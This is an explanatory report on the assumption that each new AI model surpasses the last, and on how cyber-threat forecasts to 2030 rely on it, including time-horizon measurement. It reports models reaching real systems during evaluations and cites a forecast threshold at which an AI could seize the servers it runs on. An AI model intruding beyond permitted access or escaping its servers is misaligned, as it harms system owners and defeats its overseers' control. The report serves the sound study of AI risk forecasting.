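# Will each new AI model keep surpassing the last? The assumption behind long-range cyber forecasts

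## What does it mean to say that each new AI model supersedes the last?

Cyber forecasts estimate what attackers and defenders of computer systems will be able to do at a later date, and those that look several years ahead now depend heavily on how artificial intelligence develops. For example, a forecaster in December 2026 who has to advise a bank on its cyber risk in 2030 can look up much of what she needs, including the software the bank runs, how long its staff take to fix known flaws, and which criminal groups target banks. But nobody has built the AI models of 2030 yet, so she has to assume something about them. Forecasters usually assume, often without writing it down, that AI models will keep improving and that each new one will replace the one before.

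A popular version of the idea comes from Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*. One of its four principles for working with AI, quoted in the web commentary *Worst AI Principle*, is "Assume This Is the Worst AI You Will Ever Use." This is sensible advice for someone designing a workflow, who only needs to know that today's failures may not last. A forecaster needs to know how much better the models of 2030 will be, and at what kind of work. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) presented four scenarios for 2030, developed with the OECD, ranging from stagnation to accelerating progress. They found little agreement among experts on which is most likely.

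### From training to release

The AI models discussed here are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. In the first stage of training, pre-training, developers feed the model an enormous collection of text, images and code, and adjust the weights when it makes mistakes. According to Bengio and colleagues, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In the next stage, post-training, developers train the model further on selected examples and reward outputs that human judges prefer or that a computer can verify, such as a correct sum or a working piece of code. They alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results, then combine the model with other software, such as content filters or a web browser, to make the system that customers use. GPT-5 is a model, for example, while ChatGPT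 is a system that combines several models with a chat interface and other tools.

Developers do not always release the models they build. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, chose not to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model because of safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported on 30 November that OpenAI's rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had delayed its latest model by six weeks to work on new protections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could delay it further if progress by January did not satisfy the company. A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence at a given date, so customers may not be able to buy it.

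Developers' names for their models are a rough guide at best. A generation is a major new model in a developer's line, while an update is a minor change to an existing model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement carried the subtitle "A new generation of intelligence", and in November 2026 OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presented an update within that generation. But developers choose the numbers, and no fixed amount of improvement separates an update from a new generation, so a forecast based on counting generations depends partly on marketing decisions.

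Versions of a model that share a name can differ in ability, because developers save a model at several points, called checkpoints. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that drew attention for its skill at finding software flaws, had at least two checkpoints, an early internal one and a much stronger one from April 2026. A table with one row for "Mythos Preview" would have to leave one of them out. The research group Epoch AI thinks this difference helps explain why some people saw little gap between Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, even though the April version scored well ahead on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview before release and got stronger results from a newer checkpoint it received later, including the first completion of both its cyber ranges, the simulated networks on which it tests multi-step attacks.

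Who can use a model, and for how long, depends on whether the developer releases the weights. The developer of a closed model keeps them and customers send requests over the internet, so the developer can watch for misuse, change the safeguards or switch the model off. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download the weights and run them on their own machines. Hosting sites can take down the files but not the copies people have already made, and a user with some skill can remove the safeguards. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones.

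A vulnerability is a flaw in a computer system that an attacker could use. An exploit is the code or technique used to attack it, and a patch is a change to the software that removes it. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no patch exists. Defenders try to find and patch flaws before attackers exploit them, and a model that is good at finding flaws can help either side. Google built an AI agent, Big Sleep, to help security researchers find zero-days, and in 2025 it reportedly foiled attempts to exploit one vulnerability. A criminal with an equally able model could have searched for the same flaw. The bank's forecaster therefore cannot tell whether risk will rise or fall just from knowing that models will improve.

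### Five claims in one assumption

A new model can supersede an old one in measured ability, in availability or in actual use. People who say that each model supersedes the last seldom specify which they mean, and the phrase runs together at least five claims:

1. The best available model never gets worse.
2. Each release beats its predecessor on every kind of task.
3. The rate of improvement holds.
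4. The improvement extends to cyber work.
5. The new model displaces the old one in the hands of attackers and defenders.

Any of the last four can fail while the best available model keeps improving. Saying that a release beats its predecessor on every kind of task is a strong claim, since one worse result on one skill refutes it. Bengio and colleagues describe the abilities of current systems as "jagged", meaning that a system may do well on a hard task and fail on one that looks simpler. When abilities are this uneven, a new model can easily improve on most skills and get worse at another, as some releases have.

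Each model could surpass the last without progress being steady, because the gains could keep shrinking. Whether progress is steady also depends on the scale. A line of models could gain ten points on a test every year, or it could double the length of the tasks it handles every year. Both rates are steady, but over four years they give very different pictures of 2030, so assuming that "current progress continues" says little unless the forecaster specifies the scale.

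Whether gains reach cyber work depends partly on training. Developers can reward a model automatically when a computer can check the answer, and some cyber tasks allow this. For example, a computer can test whether a patch stops an exploit. Other tasks are harder to score, such as staying unnoticed in a company's network for weeks, or deciding which of four hundred repairs a small IT team should make first. Bengio and colleagues call it unclear how far improvements will carry over to fields where training data is scarcer and performance is hard to assess, so a forecaster cannot infer cyber ability from a mathematics score alone.

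Whether a new AI model displaces older ones depends on what people can get and afford. In June 2026 OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers whom the US government had approved (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Everyone else kept using older models. *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (Willison, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 for every million tokens (fragments of text) that it reads and $40 for every million that it writes, four times the price of the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol. Someone who wants to search millions of lines of code for flaws may well settle for the cheaper model. But GPT-6.2 Astra also costs a fifth less than GPT-6 Astra did, which gives users of the older model a reason to switch.

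### Why the best score hardly ever falls

The claim that the best available model never gets worse follows almost entirely from the meaning of "best". Let $s_1, s_2, \dots, s_n$ be the scores of successive models on one skill, all on the same test. The best score so far is a running maximum:

$$M_n = \max(s_1, s_2, \dots, s_n)$$

When another model comes out, the new maximum is the larger of the old maximum and the new score:

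$$M_{n+1} = \max(M_n, s_{n+1}) \ge M_n$$

A new model raises the maximum if it is better and leaves it unchanged if it is worse, because people can keep using the old model. This doesn't depend on how AI works. The best time ever run over 100 metres also can't get worse, even if every future sprinter is slow.

The claim rules out little, as an invented example shows. One developer releases four models in turn, and a tester scores each out of 100 on three skills. The number after the slash is the best score so far.

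| Model | Finding flaws in code | Writing patches | Crossing a simulated network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 40 / 40 | 35 / 35 | 10 / 10 |
| Model 2 | 52 / 52 | 48 / 48 | 22 / 22 |
| Model 3 | 61 / 61 | 43 / 48 | 35 / 35 |
| Model 4 | 66 / 66 | 57 / 57 | 41 / 41 |

The best score on every skill rises from the first model to the last. But Model 3 writes worse patches than Model 2, so not every release beats its predecessor on every kind of task. A bank that used the models for patching and upgraded automatically would have seen its patching score drop five points when it switched to Model 3, while a chart of the best scores so far would have shown no change. Improvement in finding flaws also slows, with gains of 12 points, then 9, then 5.

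Suppose the forecaster now has to guess the flaw-finding score after four more releases. If she uses the average past gain, nearly 9 points a release, the score reaches the top of the scale. If she uses the latest gain, 5 points, it reaches 86. If the gains keep shrinking, it ends below 86, and if they stop, it stays at 66. The best model doesn't get worse in any of these cases, so the claim doesn't help her choose between them. The same is true of the OECD's scenarios, since even stagnation leaves the best score where it is. Over the four years to the end of 2030, an ability that doubles every six months grows 256-fold, and one that doubles every year grows 16-fold. The substance of a forecast's claim about AI is how fast it improves and at which skills.

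The record score can rise even when the models have not improved, because test scores contain some luck. If four models each have a true score of 50 and the test's random error has a standard deviation of 3 points, the first model will score 50 on average, but the highest of the four scores will average about 53. This effect is small compared with the jumps in the table, but it matters when a new record beats the old one by only a point or two.

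The running maximum can fall only if models become unavailable. "Best available" means the best among the models that people can still use, and that set can shrink. On 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, the company disabled both for all its customers but left its older models running, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It had released Fable 5, a limited version of the more advanced Mythos, widely only that week, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Two weeks later the government let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again. Wider access began to return on 1 July, once the government had lifted the export controls, according to *US lifts export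 controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

For nearly three weeks, ordinary Anthropic customers had to use an older model than the one they had before. The drop was temporary, and rival companies' models stayed online, so the best model on the market was never worse than the best of those. The dates also differed between groups, and for some defenders the gap lasted two weeks, so availability has to be defined for a particular group.

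A developer can also cause a drop without a government order. In the invented example, suppose the developer retires Model 2 on the day it releases Model 3, to save the cost of running both. The best available score for writing patches then falls from 48 to 43 and stays there until Model 4 arrives. If Model 2 had been open-weight, anyone with a copy could have kept using it to patch or attack software.

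## Where do long-range cyber forecasts rely on continued improvement?

The bank's forecaster can build on forecasts of AI-enabled cyberattack that several organisations and researchers have published. Few reach 2030. Most stop at 2027 or 2028, which already counts as long-range because new models arrive every few months.

### The British assessments

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, has published forecasts about AI since January 2024. Its analysts draw on classified intelligence as well as public sources, and they use the same fixed terms for probability as other British intelligence analysts. "Unlikely" means a chance of about 25 to 35%, a "realistic possibility" 40 to 50%, "likely" 55 to 75%, "highly likely" 80 to 90%, and "almost certain" 95% or more.

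The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published on 24 January 2024, covered the next two years. The agency thought AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks, mainly by improving methods that attackers already used. It also estimated how much each type of attacker would gain at each stage of an attack. It expected novice criminals to gain most from help with social engineering, which means tricking people into opening a file or giving away a password. For lateral movement, the stage where an intruder spreads from one machine to others on the same network, it expected "minimal" gains for states and organised criminals and none for novices.

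The NCSC openly assumed that there would be no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI" during the two years. Its glossary gives artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that outdoes people at most intellectual tasks, as an example. So the assumption ruled out only a very large leap, not ordinary progress. The agency asked for the assumption to be kept under review, since a breakthrough could affect malware and the discovery of zero-days. But a review that waits for a breakthrough can easily come too late, because several ordinary releases in a row may change as much as one leap would, without any single release seeming to justify reopening the forecast.

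The agency's main judgement seems to have held, at least by its own account. Sixteen months later, it still saw attackers improving old methods rather than inventing new ones. The estimates for lateral movement held up less well. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that a model completed a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network for the first time in April 2026, three months after the forecast period ended. This doesn't count against the forecast, because it was a simulation and fell just outside the two years, but a bank still using the 2024 estimates that spring had a poor guide to what the best models could do.

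The NCSC published its next assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, on 7 May 2025. The agency expected the most significant development to be the use of AI to find flaws and write exploits. Attackers already needed only days to exploit a disclosed flaw, and it judged that AI would almost certainly shorten that time. It expected only highly capable states to get the full benefit of AI in advanced operations in the near term, while most other groups would adapt commercial and open-source models. It saw only a remote chance that everyone would have AI for defence by 2027, so it expected a divide between systems that kept up with AI-enabled threats and a large number that did not.

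This time the NCSC did not repeat its assumption about breakthroughs, and warned instead that "technical surprise is likely". Its only conditional judgement was that there was a realistic possibility of critical systems becoming more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defenders' protections lagged or stayed the same. It gave no rate of progress for the models and stated no assumption about them. But it called keeping pace with frontier AI almost certainly critical "for the decade to come", which makes little sense unless frontier AI keeps improving.

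### Has a test refuted the 2025 judgement?

The May 2025 assessment also contains the prediction that later events have most called into doubt. The NCSC judged that "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" were unlikely in the period to 2027, and said that skilled people would need to stay involved. In December 2026 AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated network, Zero Energy, without human help. This result seems to contradict the NCSC's prediction, but may not prove it wrong.

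The test doesn't establish that, because the NCSC was forecasting the threat from real attackers. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and the simulated company had no security team watching for intruders. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, AISI says the results do not show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do harm in a live network. An advanced attacker usually has to do all three.

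The word "development" could be read in more than one way. If the NCSC meant that nobody would build a system capable of such attacks, the test comes much closer to contradicting it. But its next sentence is about skilled attackers staying "in the loop", which suggests that it meant attackers' actual operations.

Incidents outside simulations don't settle the matter either. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer of 2026. In most of these cases the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials, so it would be hard to call the intrusions advanced.

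The deadline is also ambiguous, because "to 2027" could mean until the year begins or until it ends. In early December 2026, the forecast therefore has either a few weeks or nearly thirteen months left. Even a clear case of a fully automated advanced attack would not show that the NCSC had misjudged the odds, since it allowed a chance of roughly 25 to 35%. Testing its judgement properly would require collecting many forecasts that it called unlikely and counting how many came true.

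The test weakens the reasoning behind the forecast. The NCSC expected skilled people to remain necessary, but in the test they weren't needed on a network with fairly strong security controls, at least when no defenders were responding. Someone making the same forecast today should give fully automated attacks a higher probability than the NCSC did in 2025.

### The move to 2028

In June 2026 the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, gave a lecture at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* summarises a new judgement from the lecture that, by 2028, attackers will likely use AI to exploit known vulnerabilities in legacy technology at scale across critical national infrastructure, such as electricity, water and hospitals.

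This forecast depends little on models improving. The flaws are already known and the systems are old, so attackers need only a model that is cheap, easy to run and good enough, not one that can discover anything new. The prediction could therefore come true even if the best models stopped improving in 2026, provided that attackers kept adopting the models that already existed and the old systems stayed in service. If operators replaced or isolated those systems in time, the prediction could fail even while models improved quickly.

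The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, published in November, extended the agency's main assessment to 2028. In its annual report, released the same month, the NCSC also judged it "highly likely" that someone would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Ransomware locks up a victim's files until the victim pays. A single attack would make this forecast correct, so it is much easier to meet than the June forecast, which required exploitation at scale.

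These forecasts also depend on how defenders use AI, and the agency's public statements differ on whether attackers or defenders will have the advantage. In September Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, argued that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers, so attacks would likely grow, as Martin reported. The November report said that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", because they own their systems and can change them, but that they would have to invest to realise it. Both can be true if attackers lead for a few years and defenders lead later, but neither follows from models getting better.

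After AISI published its results on 1 December, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their risk. In the agency's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, Peter Haigh pointed to the "unrelenting progress" of frontier models. KBY Technologies reports that the NCSC considers risk analyses from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date. That advice was for organisations reviewing their own plans, but the NCSC's May 2025 assessment is just as old. The agency also thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the latest models could break into some British company networks, particularly those that fall short of its recommended standards. It warned against concluding that AI could reliably defeat any well-protected organisation.

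The December statement includes one prediction about future models. The NCSC expects open-weight models to reach comparable cyber ability during 2027, because AISI's work suggests that they trail the frontier by four to six months. GPT-6.2 Astra was released in November, so that lag would put an open-weight equivalent between March and May, leaving a comfortable margin before the end of 2027. The prediction depends on open-weight developers continuing to improve and release their models, but not on further progress at the frontier.

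### Two forecasts without a rate

The Five Eyes are an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. On 22 June 2026, the heads of their cyber agencies issued a joint statement, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). They predicted that frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months."

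The Five Eyes cyber security agencies explicitly assume continued improvement when they say that the rapid pace of frontier AI development can make assumptions about cyber risk outdated within months. They don't specify how fast models will improve, how many months they mean, or what would count as a transformation, so the forecast is hard to score.

Parts of the agencies' statement have held up. Software makers issued patches at record rates over the following months, and Martin quotes Horne as saying that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. The December test result also exceeded at least one set of expert expectations. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as writing that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". Yet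 in early November, more than four months after the statement, experts had not observed a matching rise in exploitation. This does not refute the statement, which was about capabilities, but a bank that read "months" as the date of a wave of attacks would have expected it too early.

Koch (2026), an independent researcher, stated his assumption more plainly. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* asked what companies should expect "if agentic AI continues to improve". Agentic AI means systems that can plan and carry out a series of actions with software tools, rather than only answer as a simple chatbot does. Koch's central idea is "attack compression", meaning that AI reduces the time, skill, money or coordination an attacker needs for each step. He expects skilled groups to package AI tools and sell them to less skilled criminals, but he doesn't expect every small criminal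 to become an elite hacker.

Koch's forecast divides the three years from May 2026 into three periods. In the first six months, attackers would write more convincing phishing messages and turn published security advisories into attacks more quickly. Between six and eighteen months, AI would assist with longer parts of an attack and partly automate the search for targets. Between eighteen and thirty-six months, criminals would sell services that let more people run multi-step attacks, and capable groups would use AI to research vulnerabilities and develop exploits.

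Koch's first period has just ended without a visible surge in attacks, but this doesn't settle whether he was right, because he forecast faster and better methods and gave no number of incidents. One of his predictions for the last period already looks too late. The NCSC judged in May 2025 that attackers were almost certainly using AI in vulnerability research and exploit development, so only the extent of that use could still be new in 2028. Koch based much of his forecast on that NCSC assessment, so the bank's forecaster should not treat the two as independent opinions where they agree.

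### AI 2027 and the trend that speeds up

In the scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, AI takes over AI research and progress accelerates sharply. Its security supplement, *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), quantifies what this would mean for hacking. The supplement follows the scenario's "racing" branch to December 2027, using an invented US company called OpenBrain to represent the leading developer.

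Dean measured ability with a "hacking horizon", the length of hacking task at which an AI succeeds half the time, measured by how long a team of five top professionals would need. These are his estimates and projections for OpenBrain's best internal model, along with its score on Cybench, a set of 40 problems from professional hacking competitions. The last column is the assumed speed of the company's AI research compared with research without AI help.

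| Date | Cybench score | Hacking horizon | AI research speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 40% | 10 minutes | 1.05× |
| December 2025 | 80% | 50 minutes | 1.3× |
| December 2026 | 100% | 5 hours | 2× |
| April 2027 | – | 24 hours | 5× |
| August 2027 | – | 400 hours | 25× |
| December 2027 | – | 200,000 hours | 1,000× |

Dean first fitted a logistic curve to the Cybench scores, which is an S-shaped curve that rises quickly in the middle and levels off near the maximum. He then converted scores into hacking horizons. The hardest Cybench problem took the fastest human team 25 hours, but competition organisers choose problems that can be solved, and real attackers spend time on approaches that lead nowhere. Dean assumed that a team would typically have to try about five approaches, so he divided the 25 hours by five. A perfect Cybench score therefore corresponds to a hacking horizon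 of five hours.

After that the benchmark can't measure further improvement, because a score can't go above 100%. For 2027 Dean assumed that hacking ability would follow the speed of AI research, and he extended the horizon using the scenario's figures for that speed. Finally he converted the horizon into numbers of people. For August 2027, the five-person team works 400 hours each, or 2,000 hours in total, which equals the work of 250 hackers in an eight-hour day.

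Most of the forecast depends on the change of method at the end of 2026. The horizon doubles about every five months in the first two years, then about every 24 days in 2027. If it kept growing sixfold a year, as it does during 2026, it would reach 30 hours by December 2027 instead of 200,000.

A slower growth rate also delays the events that Dean forecasts. In a poll of about ten people at a security workshop, the average answer was that an AI would need a horizon of roughly 3,000 hours to take control of the servers it ran on. His projection passes that level around October 2027. Changing only the growth rate, to sixfold a year, would move that date to mid-2030.

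The forecast rises most steeply in 2027, so most of it remains untested. The figures for December 2026 are hard to check from outside because they describe a company's best internal model, and Dean warned that many of the predictions were highly uncertain. His supplement and the NCSC's second assessment appeared within about a month of each other and covered much the same period. The NCSC expected skilled attackers to remain necessary, while Dean projected that by the end of 2027 one company's AI could do the daily work of about 100,000 top hackers. Dean was following one scenario and the NCSC was giving probabilities, so the two don't strictly contradict each other, but they differ largely because of how fast each expected the models to improve.

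### From benchmark scores to damage

None of these forecasts puts a price on the attacks, which is what a bank would most like to know. The non-profit SaferAI has tried to supply one. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of particular kinds of attack, including ransomware and the disruption of infrastructure. Each estimates the economic damage in a year from four quantities: the number of attackers $N$, the attempts each one makes per year $A$, the probability that an attempt succeeds $P$, and the damage from each success $D$. Leaving uncertainty aside, the expected annual damage is

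$$R = N \times A \times P \times D$$

To estimate $P$, the researchers divide an attack into the steps listed in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The attacker must complete every necessary step, so small improvements at each one compound. An attack with four independent steps, each with a 50% chance of success, succeeds about 6% of the time. If AI raises each chance to 60%, the attack's overall chance rises to about 13%.

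The researchers first estimate all four quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI, based on past cases, threat intelligence and expert review. They then add AI using two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. The second uses real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. Experts see which benchmark tasks an AI can do and estimate how many attackers there would then be, how often they would attack, how likely they would be to succeed and how much damage they would do. Future capability enters the calculation here because a better model has a higher score, which changes the estimates.

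An invented example shows how the numbers combine:

| | No AI | Current AI | AI that completes every benchmark task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 20 | 24 | 30 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 8% | 12% |
| Damage per success | $1.0m | $1.1m | $1.2m |
| Expected damage per year | $10m | $31.7m | $86.4m |

With current AI, no quantity rises by more than 60%, but the expected damage more than triples. The real models are more complicated because the experts give a range for every estimate. A computer draws values from those ranges many times and calculates the damage each time, which gives a spread of possible results.

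Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate the effect of AI in one of the nine scenarios. The experts discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. For the other scenarios, the researchers used language models to simulate experts, and one human specialist checked the results for implausible values. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the language models often predicted much smaller effects than the human experts did.

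In seven of the nine scenarios, estimated damage was higher with the AI available at the time of the study than without AI. The estimates were significantly higher still at saturation, the point at which AI could reliably do every task in the benchmarks. None of the four quantities accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios. The experts disagreed more about AI's effect as the benchmark tasks got harder, so the estimates are least certain for the capable models that long-range forecasts concern. The researchers advise against using the exact figures for decisions yet.

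The models estimate the damage at a given score but not when AI will reach it, so someone else has to predict the date. Two forecasters could use the same model and get very different figures for 2028 just because one expected faster progress. Without a date, the forecast also can't yet be checked against events the way a judgement about 2027 can.

The benchmarks also set a ceiling on estimated damage, because once AI can do every task, a stronger model can't score higher. Dean got past the same problem by assuming that hacking ability would follow the speed of AI research. Murray and colleagues stop at the ceiling, which is more cautious but leaves the bank with no estimate for anything beyond it. Their mapping also gives the same damage for the same score in any year, although by 2030 defenders may have better tools and fewer old systems.

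### Little change, a trend or several scenarios

The NCSC's January 2024 forecast comes closest of these to assuming little change, although the agency ruled out only a breakthrough. The agency's May 2025 assessment, the Five Eyes statement, Koch's forecast and the *AI 2027* supplement all extend a trend, but only the supplement's trend becomes much steeper in the final year. SaferAI's models can be used with any view of the future, because the user chooses the score.

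The NCSC's June 2026 judgement about legacy technology relies mainly on existing abilities spreading to more attackers, as does the agency's prediction about open-weight models. A forecaster who doubts that frontier progress will last has good reason to doubt the 200,000-hour hacking horizon, but much less reason to doubt that attackers will use AI against old, unpatched systems.

Finland's *Cybersecurity Scenarios 2035* looks furthest ahead, and it uses several scenarios, while the others mostly describe one expected future. This is reasonable over nine years, because nobody can say with confidence how good the models will be. It also makes the forecast harder to prove wrong, because one of the scenarios may fit whatever happens. A bank using a set of scenarios to decide how much to spend on defence next year still needs some view of how likely each one is.

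## How is progress measured, and how does a trend become a forecast?

The bank's forecaster needs a record of how fast models have improved to put a date or a probability on any future ability. Ordinary test scores make a poor record. Each test covers a narrow band of difficulty, so models fail nearly all of it at first and pass nearly all of it a few years later. A score on one test also has no fixed relation to a score on the next. To address these problems, the research non-profit METR measures ability by how long the same work takes humans, and Epoch AI combines many tests into one index.

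### From human hours to a time horizon

METR's method comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). A time horizon, like Dean's hacking horizon, is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a human expert needs for the task.

The researchers assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, that a computer could score. The easiest, such as picking the shell script out of a list of four files, took people seconds. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another took 56 minutes, and the longest tasks took around 30 hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks against the clock, with bonuses for speed. The researchers discarded failed attempts and took the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric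 mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half, so a single slow worker affects the geometric mean less.

AI models then attempted the same tasks, about eight times each, and the researchers marked every attempt as a success or a failure. Finally they fitted a curve for each model that relates its chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big)$$

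Here $t$ is the length of the task, $h$ is the model's 50% horizon, and $\beta$ sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the two logarithms cancel, so the predicted chance of success is $\sigma(0)$, or one half. Because of the logarithm, each doubling of task length changes the value inside the brackets by the same amount, whether from one minute to two or from four hours to eight.

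The same curve gives the horizon at any other success rate. For 80%, the expression inside $\sigma$ has to equal about 1.39, so

$$h_{80} = h \cdot 2^{-1.39/\beta}$$

Kwa and colleagues estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Those figures imply a $\beta$ of about 0.7, so the model should complete about a third of two-hour tasks and a fifth of four-hour ones. Which success rate matters depends on the user. An attacker who can try many times may be content with 50% or much less, while a bank that wants a model to patch its systems unsupervised needs far more than 80%.

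These numbers are easy to misread. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish several times faster. A model's chance of success at its 50% horizon also varies from task to task. GPT-5, with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, always solved about a third of tasks of roughly that length, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't make a thousand-hour task. By this measure, searching an enormous program for simple flaws may be a short task repeated many times, even if it would take one person years.

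To get a trend, the researchers plot the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. A straight line on that chart means that the horizon doubles at regular intervals:

$$H(m) = H_0 \cdot 2^{m/T}$$

$H_0$ is the starting horizon, $m$ is the number of months since the start, and $T$ is the doubling time. The fit becomes a forecast when someone sets $m$ to a future month. Kwa and colleagues did this and forecast that the horizon would reach one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031.

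The past exponential growth is a finding, since release dates play no part in estimating the individual horizons, but its continuation is an assumption. METR reports that an exponential fitted the models up to March 2025 much better than a straight line in hours. It rejected an S-shaped curve because it had seen no sign of a slowdown, and because the early part of such a curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. That is a good reason not to publish a ceiling, but it also means that a good exponential fit to past models can't rule one out.

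### Sixteen minutes, three years on

AISI applies the method to tasks in which a model has to find and exploit weaknesses in small, self-contained systems. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months the following February. Projecting 36 months ahead from Sonnet 4.5, to September 2028, gives

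$$16 \times 2^{36/8} \approx 362 \text{ minutes} \approx 6 \text{ hours}$$

$$16 \times 2^{36/4.7} \approx 3{,}235 \text{ minutes} \approx 54 \text{ hours}$$

So the same model and formula give less than a working day or more than a working week, depending on which of two doubling-time estimates, made three months apart, the forecaster uses. The calculation shows how sensitive the result is to the doubling time and is not a prediction for 2028. AISI likewise says its fitted curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law.

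Small errors in the doubling time matter too. When AISI left out one model at a time, its 4.7-month estimate ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months. This table uses all four values to project forward from the same 16 minutes.

| Doubling time | September 2026 | September 2027 | September 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 45 minutes | 2.1 hours | 6 hours |
| 5.0 months | 1.4 hours | 7.4 hours | 39 hours |
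| 4.7 months | 1.6 hours | 9.2 hours | 54 hours |
| 4.1 months | 2.0 hours | 15 hours | 117 hours |

After one year, the bottom three rows differ by about 40 minutes. After three years, the largest is three times the smallest, only because AISI dropped a different model in each. Over a long period, an error in the starting horizon matters less than an error in the doubling time. If Sonnet 4.5's true horizon were 32 minutes, every figure in the table would double, and each curve would reach any given level one doubling time sooner.

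Models released in 2026 appear to have passed the slower curve's 2028 value. AISI's suite contained six tasks that AISI estimated would take an expert eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. Six tasks are a small sample, but these results are hard to reconcile with an 80% horizon of only six hours. In April 2026, the date of the stronger Mythos Preview checkpoint, the slower curve is at 29 minutes and the faster one at 45.

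METR's software tasks provide a similar case. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a forecast she made in January, when the longest measured 50% horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median to 24 hours in case progress had sped up, and set her 80th percentile at 40 hours. By early March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and she already thought her forecast was much too low. But she didn't take the 12 hours literally, because the 95% confidence interval ran from about 5 to 66 hours. The low end was about the same as the previous best model's horizon, so the estimate alone was weak evidence of a jump.

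The uncertainty bands on a projection can also make it look more certain than it is. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the economics of coding agents, extends METR's trend to tasks that take a working week, month and year. It gets its bands by redrawing the sample of models 10,000 times and refitting the line each time, and it states that they reflect variation between models and not the uncertainty in METR's tasks. The bands also assume that the trend will continue, which is the assumption a bank planning for 2030 would most want tested.

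### What distorts the measurement

The method depends on knowing how long people take to do each task, but often nobody has timed them. AISI timed experts on over a third of its cyber tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, included timed human attempts for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The measured time also depends on who is timed. Kwa and colleagues found that, on problems from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it.

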